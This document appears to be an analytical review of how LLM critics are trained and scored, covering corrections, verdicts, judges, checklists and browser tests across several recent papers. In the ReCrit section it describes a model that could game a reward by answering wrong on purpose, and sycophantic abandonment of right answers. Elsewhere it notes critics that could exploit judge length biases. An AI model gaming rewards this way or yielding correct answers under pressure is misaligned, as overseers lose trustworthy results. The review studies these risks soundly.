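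Removing the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage lowered verdict accuracy by 5 points on MATH and 8 on AQuA. On AQuA, the critic lost everything it had learned about judging in the first stage. Correction accuracy also fell, by 1.3 points on MATH and 3.2 on AQuA. The AQuA drop is only eight questions out of 254, so the evidence that verdict training improves corrections is weaker than the evidence that it preserves verdicts.

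To test whether the advice itself had improved, the researchers also paired each critic with a perfect verifier, which used the answer key to tell right answers from wrong ones, so the critic only had to give useful feedback. All the methods did better with the verifier, and *Critique-RL* still did best across models and datasets, so its advantage can't come only from better verdicts. The researchers conclude that learning to judge also helps a critic give useful advice. That is plausible, but the complete method also trains on corrections, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the verdict reward.

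Another of their tests shows that verdict accuracy can matter little to the outcome. They used a stronger reasoning model as the solver on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in mathematics, science and finance, and 21.6% of its first answers were correct.

| Critic | Verdict accuracy | Accuracy after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 24.4% | 29.8% |
| CTRL | 21.3% | 29.0% |
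| Critique-RL | 51.1% | 30.4% |

*Critique-RL* doubled the fine-tuned critic's verdict accuracy but raised the final result by less than a point. A critic that approved every answer would have been 21.6% accurate, so the two weaker critics probably approved nearly everything. The solver still gained 7 to 8 points with them, which suggests much of the gain came from answering again.

### Teaching a model when to keep its answer

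ReCrit, by Xu and colleagues, trains a model to review its own answers, so it does not produce a critic for other models' answers. The model answers a science question, a user's message challenges, questions or supports the answer without analyzing it, and the same model answers again.

In one example, the model has to say how many carbon signals a certain cube-shaped molecule produces in a spectrum. It first answers three. When the user asks it to check, it finds that it had treated different carbon positions as equivalent and corrects its answer to five.

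A model that changes its answer whenever it is challenged would also have changed it here. Xu and colleagues therefore treat giving up a right answer as a separate failure, which they call sycophancy, and penalize it as strongly as they reward a repair. During training, they choose the tone of the user's message at random, so the model can't learn that a challenge always means it was wrong. Answers that stay wrong receive only a small penalty, because the model may not have learned the subject. Setting that penalty too high made the model repair less and give up more right answers.

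They tested Qwen3.5-9B on three sets of questions in chemistry, biology and earth science, adding one part of the method at a time. The figures are averages over the three sets, and the numbers of repaired and spoiled answers are given as shares of all questions.

| Training | First answer right | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after the challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.3% | 2.8% | 2.7% | 45.4% |
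| Reward for a right final answer | 44.9% | 3.9% | 3.7% | 45.0% |
| Separate rewards for the four transitions | 45.9% | 7.5% | 3.3% | 50.1% |
| Adjusted weights for the four transitions | 46.1% | 7.3% | 2.2% | 51.2% |
| Extra weight on the second answer | 46.6% | 8.1% | 1.7% | 53.0% |
| Separate model that picks the final answer | 46.6% | 13.5% | 4.6% | 55.6% |

Rewarding the final answer made the model change its answer more often, both from wrong to right and from right to wrong, with no net gain. Rewarding the transitions from first to final answer led the model to correct more wrong answers without spoiling many more right ones. Xu and colleagues explain that a reward for the final answer gives the same score to a model that corrected its answer and one that was right all along. This only partly explains the result, because whatever the first answer was, that reward still favors a correct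 final answer.

In the last row, after training, a separate model reads the candidate answers and picks one. This step added 2.6 points of accuracy but nearly tripled the number of spoiled answers. The complete system abandoned about 10% of its initially right answers, compared with 6% for the untrained model and under 4% for the trained model without this step. Because the method is meant to stop models from giving up right answers, the version without the extra model looks better. Its repair and spoiling rates also give it a higher break-even point, at a base accuracy of about 81% instead of 72%.

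A model could exploit the transition reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose, because it receives 1 for being wrong and then right but only 0.6 for being right both times. Xu and colleagues reduce this risk by training mainly on the second answer. The 9B model's first answers did not get worse. A 4B model's first answers got worse by about one point on average, which is too little to show that the model was getting them wrong on purpose.

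Xu and colleagues' table also shows that Qwen3-max, a much larger model, abandoned 12 of its 88 initially right answers on the biology questions, or about 14%. They give the rate as 6.98%, but that is a share of all the questions.

### Filtering and rewarding by successful corrections

Successful corrections can also be used to filter training data. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, by Tang and colleagues, describes SCRIT, a method that uses no reward. Qwen2.5-72B is given a correct reference solution while it critiques and corrects another solution, and it then checks its own correction. If it finds no error, the critique becomes training data. About 51% of 665,000 critiques passed, and the researchers trained the model on 170,000 of them without showing it the reference solutions.

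The filter favored easy problems, passing 92% of the critiques on GSM8K but only 27% of those on olympiad problems. On RealCritic's balanced set, the trained model's accuracy after correction rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. Its average F1 for finding the first wrong step rose from 37.8 to 45.0 on ProcessBench and a similar test. When the researchers left out the filter in a smaller experiment, the step-finding score fell by 3.0 points and the accuracy of corrections by only 0.8. Selecting critiques by the corrections they led to therefore seems to have helped the model locate errors more than fix them.

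*Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training* (Bao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses the success rate of corrections as a reward and gives no reward for the verdict. One model solves a problem, critiques its solution and writes several corrections. The critique's reward is the share of those corrections that are right, minus 1 if hand-written rules detect a made-up claim in the critique. Without this penalty, a bad critique could get a full reward because the model got the answer right anyway.

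Qwen2.5-7B trained this way averaged 78.4% on four mathematics tests, compared with 74.8% for the best competing method. But the training also rewards the first solution and the final correction, so the gain could come from better problem-solving as well as better critiques.

### What each reward neglects

The verdict reward doesn't directly distinguish a useful explanation from a vague one. It also counts a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad, although one may do far more harm to the final answers than the other. *RefCritic*'s reinforcement learning results suggest that a critic can still learn to give useful advice under this reward, especially when it has to reason at length to reach the right verdict.

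The correction reward does not score the verdict, and it can credit a critic when the solver would have fixed the answer anyway or when the critique gives the answer away. *RefCritic* removed critiques that gave away solutions from its supervised training data, but its later reward does not penalize them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), which uses critiques from a weaker model to train a stronger one, tries to prevent this undeserved credit by keeping a critique only if the revised answer is right and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

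Correction rewards also give the critic no credit for flagging errors that the solver can't repair. This matters if people want to use the critic to decide which answers to trust, since those may be the errors they most need to know about. A double reward like *RefCritic*'s still gives the critic credit for flagging them.

The methods also differ in what their main results report:

| Method | Training signal | Verdicts | Corrections | Right answers spoiled |
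|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RefCritic* | Verdicts, then both | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Critique-RL* | Verdicts, then both | Yes | Yes | Only as curves during training |
| CTRL (Xie and colleagues) | Corrections | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a share of all problems |
| ReCrit (Xu and colleagues) | Transitions between right and wrong | No, the model gives none | Yes | Yes, as a share of all questions |
| SCRIT (Tang and colleagues) | Critiques filtered by their corrections | Yes, for the first wrong step | Yes | No |
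| Bao and colleagues | Corrections | No | Yes | No |

Of the six, only CTRL has final figures for all three. The missing figures matter most for *RefCritic*, because its reward is the same whether a false alarm ruins a right answer or does no harm. Its critics raised accuracy on every mathematics test, but the solvers initially got at most 78% of the problems right. Without the right-to-wrong rate, readers cannot estimate whether the same critics would help a solver that is right 95% of the time.

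## Can corrections be scored when there is no answer key?

Researchers can score corrections without an answer key, but they need a judge to compare the drafts, and the score is only as reliable as that judge. No key says which of two essays, pieces of advice or designs is right. A person or another language model therefore rates the first draft and the revised one, and the critic gets credit for the difference:

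gain = judge's score for the revised draft − judge's score for the first draft

Researchers score corrections partly to avoid relying on verdicts, but in open-ended work they still need a judge's verdict on each draft. Checklists and automatic tests reduce the judge's role but do not eliminate it.

### How a judge can distort the score

If a judge overrates every revised draft by the same amount, critics still rank in the right order, though they all look more helpful than they are. An error that varies between critics can change the order. Suppose critic A improves essays by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale and makes them 30% longer, while critic B improves them by 0.4 points and doesn't change their length. If the judge adds 0.1 points for every 10% of extra length, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4.

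Language models used as judges have a known bias toward longer text, as Lan and colleagues point out. A bias toward a certain style would distort their judgments in the same way.

The critic and the judge may also share a bias. This is most likely when they are the same model, or when one was trained on the other's output. The critic then recommends changes that the judge scores highly whether or not they are improvements, and both miss the same faults.

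A third problem is that a correction can damage parts of the text that the critique did not mention. A solver usually rewrites the whole draft, so it can lose a good paragraph while fixing a weak one. The right-to-wrong rate captures such losses when there is an answer key, but otherwise they count only if the judge notices them.

In 2024, Lan and colleagues measured how much the human-checked references in CriticEval help GPT-4 grade critiques. GPT-4's grades correlated with people's grades at 0.66 with a reference and 0.47 without one, while the average person reached 0.79. For corrections graded with references, the correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.87 for people. With concise references, GPT-4 also showed no sign of grading longer critiques higher. But people have to check a reference for every draft, and a good revision that differs from the reference may lose marks.

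CriticEval also shows how conclusions can depend on who does the scoring. It had models correct answers with no feedback, with their own feedback, or with the reference feedback. GPT-4 graded the corrections in translation, chat, question answering, summaries and harmlessness, while those in mathematics and code were checked with answer keys and test programs.

| Feedback | Corrections graded by GPT-4 (1 to 10) | Mathematics and code that passed the check |
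|---|---|---|
| None | 5.16 | 14.4% |
| The model's own | 5.48 | 13.0% |
| Reference feedback | 7.12 | 43.7% |

The models' own feedback seemed to help slightly on tasks judged by GPT-4 and to hurt slightly on tasks with an answer key. Lan and colleagues conclude that models struggle to improve their own work on hard reasoning tasks. The experiment also does not rule out the possibility that GPT-4 rewarded changes that were not real improvements.

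The last row probably makes the reference feedback look better than it is. GPT-4 wrote the reference corrections right after the reference feedback, before people revised both, so a solver that follows the feedback will tend to produce something close to the reference correction that GPT-4 grades against.

### Larger critics and larger solvers

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested whether the gain depends more on the critic or on the solver, which they call the actor. They used 1,000 tasks from WritingBench, a writing benchmark with its own automatic evaluator, and measured three things:

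- Critique quality is a rating by gpt-oss-120B, which sees the task, the draft and the critique. It rates how specific, actionable and complete the critique is, whether it puts the main problems first, whether it describes the draft accurately, and whether it is constructive.
- Adherence is a rating by gpt-oss-120B of how well the revision carries out the critique. The judge now sees the revision too, and asks whether it deals with the main requests, covers them fully, follows their intended meaning and changes more than the wording. It is told not to rate the writing itself.
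- Gain is the WritingBench evaluator's score for the revision minus its score for the first draft.

They first replaced a smaller critic with a larger one, keeping the draft and solver the same. Then they replaced a smaller solver with a larger one, keeping the draft and critique the same. The table gives the change in each score on a 10-point scale.

| Replacement | Critique quality | Adherence | Gain |
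|---|---|---|---|
| Critic 8B → 32B, solver Qwen3-4B | +0.165 | −0.169 | +0.060 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, solver Qwen3-8B | +0.132 | −0.223 | +0.094 |
| Critic 8B → 32B, solver Qwen3-32B | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, solver Llama-3.2-3B | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Critic 8B → 70B, solver Llama-3.1-8B | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |
| Solver Qwen3-4B → 32B | same critique | +1.296 | +0.375 |
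| Solver Qwen3-8B → 32B | same critique | +1.001 | +0.314 |
| Solver Llama-3.2-3B → 70B | same critique | +1.759 | +0.561 |
| Solver Llama-3.1-8B → 70B | same critique | +1.094 | +0.322 |

A larger critic raised the gain by 0.09 points on average, and a larger solver raised it by 0.39. Kim and colleagues conclude that a critique's usefulness depends on the solver that acts on it.

The evidence about critics is weaker than it looks. The judge rated the larger critics' critiques only about 0.2 points higher, so we shouldn't expect a large gain from them. The gain did rise in all five comparisons. However, the two smaller Qwen solvers followed the better critiques less closely, which needs explaining.

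The comparison of solvers has no control in which each solver revises the draft without a critique. A 70-billion-parameter model would probably improve a 3-billion-parameter model's draft without one, so the higher gain doesn't show that larger models benefit more from the same advice. The adherence scores are better evidence that larger models follow the advice more closely.

In one task, the solver revises a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shapes its conflict, characters and themes. The smaller critic proposed adding a former rival, a link between calligraphy and freedom, and an ending that shows the effect on society. The solver made most of these changes. The larger critic proposed a redesign connecting the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Its critique scored higher than the smaller critic's (9.00 against 8.33), but the solver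 used only isolated pieces of it, so adherence was lower (3.50 against 8.75).

In another case, the task was to write a love poem of 12 to 16 lines. The larger critic proposed a new structure, and the revision grew to 17 lines. Kim and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the problem, so the cases do not show how common it is.

### A reward for advice the solver can use

Kim and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B as a critic with a reward called TAISCORE. The judge, gpt-oss-120B, reads the task, draft, critique and revision together and gives one score from 1 to 10 for whether the critique finds a real weakness, the solver acts on it and that aspect of the text improves. This should prevent the critic from getting credit for unrelated improvements. But it also focuses the judge on the aspect the critique mentions, making damage elsewhere easier to miss. The judge also checks that the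 revision still fits the original task, which gives some protection.

The same solver then revised the same WritingBench drafts with different feedback. The drafts scored 72.33 out of 100 on average.

| Feedback | Gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| No critique | +0.97 |
| The trained critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B's critique | +1.49 |
| The trained critic's critique of this draft | +2.78 |

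About 1.8 of the 2.78 points therefore depended on the critique. Controls like these also help correct for judge bias. If the WritingBench evaluator overrates rewritten text in general, it will also overrate the revisions made without a critique, and the bias cancels out in the comparison. The bias would not cancel out if the evaluator gave higher scores to the specific changes that the trained critic recommends.

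Testing a critic with a different judge from the one used in training makes it less likely that good results only reflect the training judge's preferences. To check the training judge, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 score 800 revisions, four for each of 200 tasks. When neither judge rated two revisions as tied, they preferred the same one 77.9% of the time. Even perfect agreement would not rule out a bias shared by both judges.

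Three students also compared pairs of texts for 50 prompts without knowing which system wrote them. By majority vote, a solver trained on the critic's revisions beat the original solver on 42 prompts and lost on 3, with 5 ties. This is good evidence that the training improved the writing. But the students did not compare drafts before and after a critique, so they did not directly check the gains in the table.

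### CriticGen and its judge

*CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports how often revisions improve answers and how often they make them worse. One model writes scoring criteria for each question and answer, about eight on average. For each criterion, a second model scores the answer from 0 to 5, explains the score, suggests a change and rewrites the answer. GPT-5 then scores the old and new answers on that criterion.

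| Model | Improved | Unchanged | Degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 56.71% | 15.87% | 27.42% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 69.49% | 19.75% | 10.76% |
| CriticGen, trained from Qwen2.5-7B | 73.17% | 20.11% | 6.72% |

Training raised the share of improved answers by about 4 points and lowered the share of degraded ones by the same amount. Two larger untrained models each beat CriticGen on one measure. Ministral-3-14B improved 73.79% of answers, and Qwen2.5-32B degraded only 4.32%.

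These figures are hard to trust as a measure of improvement because GPT-5 wrote the criteria, scores, explanations, suggestions and rewritten answers that CriticGen learned from. A model trained to write like GPT-5 may do well when GPT-5 grades it, even if its answers are no better.

Du and colleagues kept a training example only if Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it the same score as GPT-5. This removes some of GPT-5's quirks, but not biases that all three models share. It also removes the cases that were hardest to score.

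Another of their results suggests that CriticGen learned the habits of its graders. On held-out data from the same source, training raised the correlation between the 7B model's scores and the reference scores from 0.64 to 0.95. On Feedback Bench, an outside test in a different format, training raised it only from 0.752 to 0.756.

The 6.72% also counts only damage on the criterion under review. If the criterion is clarity, a rewrite that makes the explanation clearer but introduces a wrong number counts as improved. The questions are mostly mathematics and reasoning problems, and many have known answers, which Du and colleagues could have used to measure how often a rewrite turned a right answer wrong.

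The shares of answers that improve or get worse also depend on the drafts, because an answer that starts at 5 cannot improve and one that starts at 0 cannot get worse. A test with more weak drafts will therefore show more improvement. Some of the changes may also be noise, because GPT-5 doesn't always give the same answer the same score. Its scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the reference scores, which were earlier GPT-5 scores that the other two models had matched.

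The trained model still seems to benefit from explaining itself. A 4B version that wrote a score, a reason and a suggestion before rewriting improved 73.54% of answers, while a version trained to produce only the rewrite improved 62.35%. GPT-5 judged both, so its preferences could account for part of the 11-point gap, but the two versions learned from the same source.

### Checklists

A checklist replaces one broad judgment with many narrow ones. RefineBench, by Lee and colleagues, grades each problem with an average of 9.9 yes-or-no questions. About a third of the problems are mathematics, and most of the rest come from other fields, including law and the humanities.

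Some universities and examiners had already written grading criteria. For the other problems, language models drafted the questions from a reference answer and the researchers revised them. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the questions and found 96.1% suitable.

GPT-4.1 then answers every checklist question again after each revision, including those about parts that nobody asked the solver to change, so the scores also reflect anything the revision made worse. When revising without feedback, DeepSeek-R1 met 44.1% of the checklist items after its first revision and 33.1% after its second. In that second revision, 19.1% of all items went from met to unmet and 8.1% went from unmet to met.

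The benchmark's main score doesn't show this loss. It counts an answer as a success only if the answer meets every item, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% after the first revision and 8.6% after the second. Researchers who want to know whether revising does harm should therefore also report the results for each item.

Checklists can also show whether a solver improves anything beyond what the feedback covers. When Lee and colleagues told models about only half of the checklist items, the models fixed those accurately but struggled with the rest. Scoring the two halves separately therefore shows how much of a gain comes only from grading the same items that the feedback covered.

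A model still decides whether an answer meets each item. The experts checked the items but not GPT-4.1's judgments. Lee and colleagues did test GPT-4.1 on the reference answers and removed the 1.1% of items it marked as unmet. This catches items that GPT-4.1 marks too strictly, but it would not show whether GPT-4.1 marks items as met too easily.

A list of things to include probably also gives the judge little reason to penalize padding. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law by revising its answers without feedback, while most models gained little or nothing in science and mathematics. This may be because legal essays benefit more from a second look, or because essays that get longer with each revision have more chances to meet another item on the list. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

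### Tests that run

For software, a program can do much of the judging. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, train a model called WebLoop to write a web page, criticize it and rewrite it. A browser then clicks through the page and checks whether it behaves as it should. Each training task has about 28 such checks. The reward for a page is

0.50 × T + 0.25 × E + 0.25 × I

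where T is the share of interactions that work, E is the share of explicit requirements that the page meets, and I is the share of implicit ones, such as keeping data consistent after an edit.

The critic sees the requirements and the code but not the test results. Its helpfulness score is the average reward of three revisions that follow its critique, minus the reward of the first draft. The same tests score every draft, so a longer or more polished page scores higher only if more of it works.

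The tests also distinguish between critics whose verdicts are equally good. In one example, two critiques of a petition page gave the same verdict on every requirement. Both said signing was broken. One explained that the code treated opening the petition as signing it, which disabled the button. The solver fixed that and the test passed. The other attributed the problem to the way a window closed. The solver changed that, but signing still didn't work.

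Browser tests can also catch faults that a correction introduces. On another page, the critic rightly said that nothing showed users which topics they had liked. While adding an indicator, the solver confused a user's own like with the total number of likes. This broke the counter, and its test went from passing to failing. A judge reading the critique and looking for the missing feature could easily have approved the revision.

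Meng and colleagues also found that revised pages scored 54.0 on average after the longest critiques and 38.5 after the shortest. Since browser tests do not reward length, a long critique may sometimes contain more useful advice. But they did not control critique length, so they treat this result as descriptive, not as proof that longer critiques help.

People and models still have to decide what to test. Implicit requirements make up 53.9% of the requirements in the training tasks, and each is someone's view of how a page ought to behave. To check that the tests were workable, Meng and colleagues had three models each build a page for every task and kept the task only if at least 60% of the interactions worked on each of the three pages. Two reviewers also audited a sample of the tests and removed faulty ones. Some tests that reject a good page could still remain.

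On 300 interactions, the automatic evaluator agreed with one human reviewer 88% of the time and with the other 90%. The two reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often, 92% of the time.

The choice of tests can still change how useful a critic appears. Meng and colleagues compared WebLoop with a model trained to revise its pages without a critique. WebLoop scored only 1.5 points higher (41.5 against 40.0) on WebRise, a benchmark with the same kind of tests as the training tasks, but 12.2 points higher (38.9 against 26.7) on WebGen-Bench, which has its own checks for websites.
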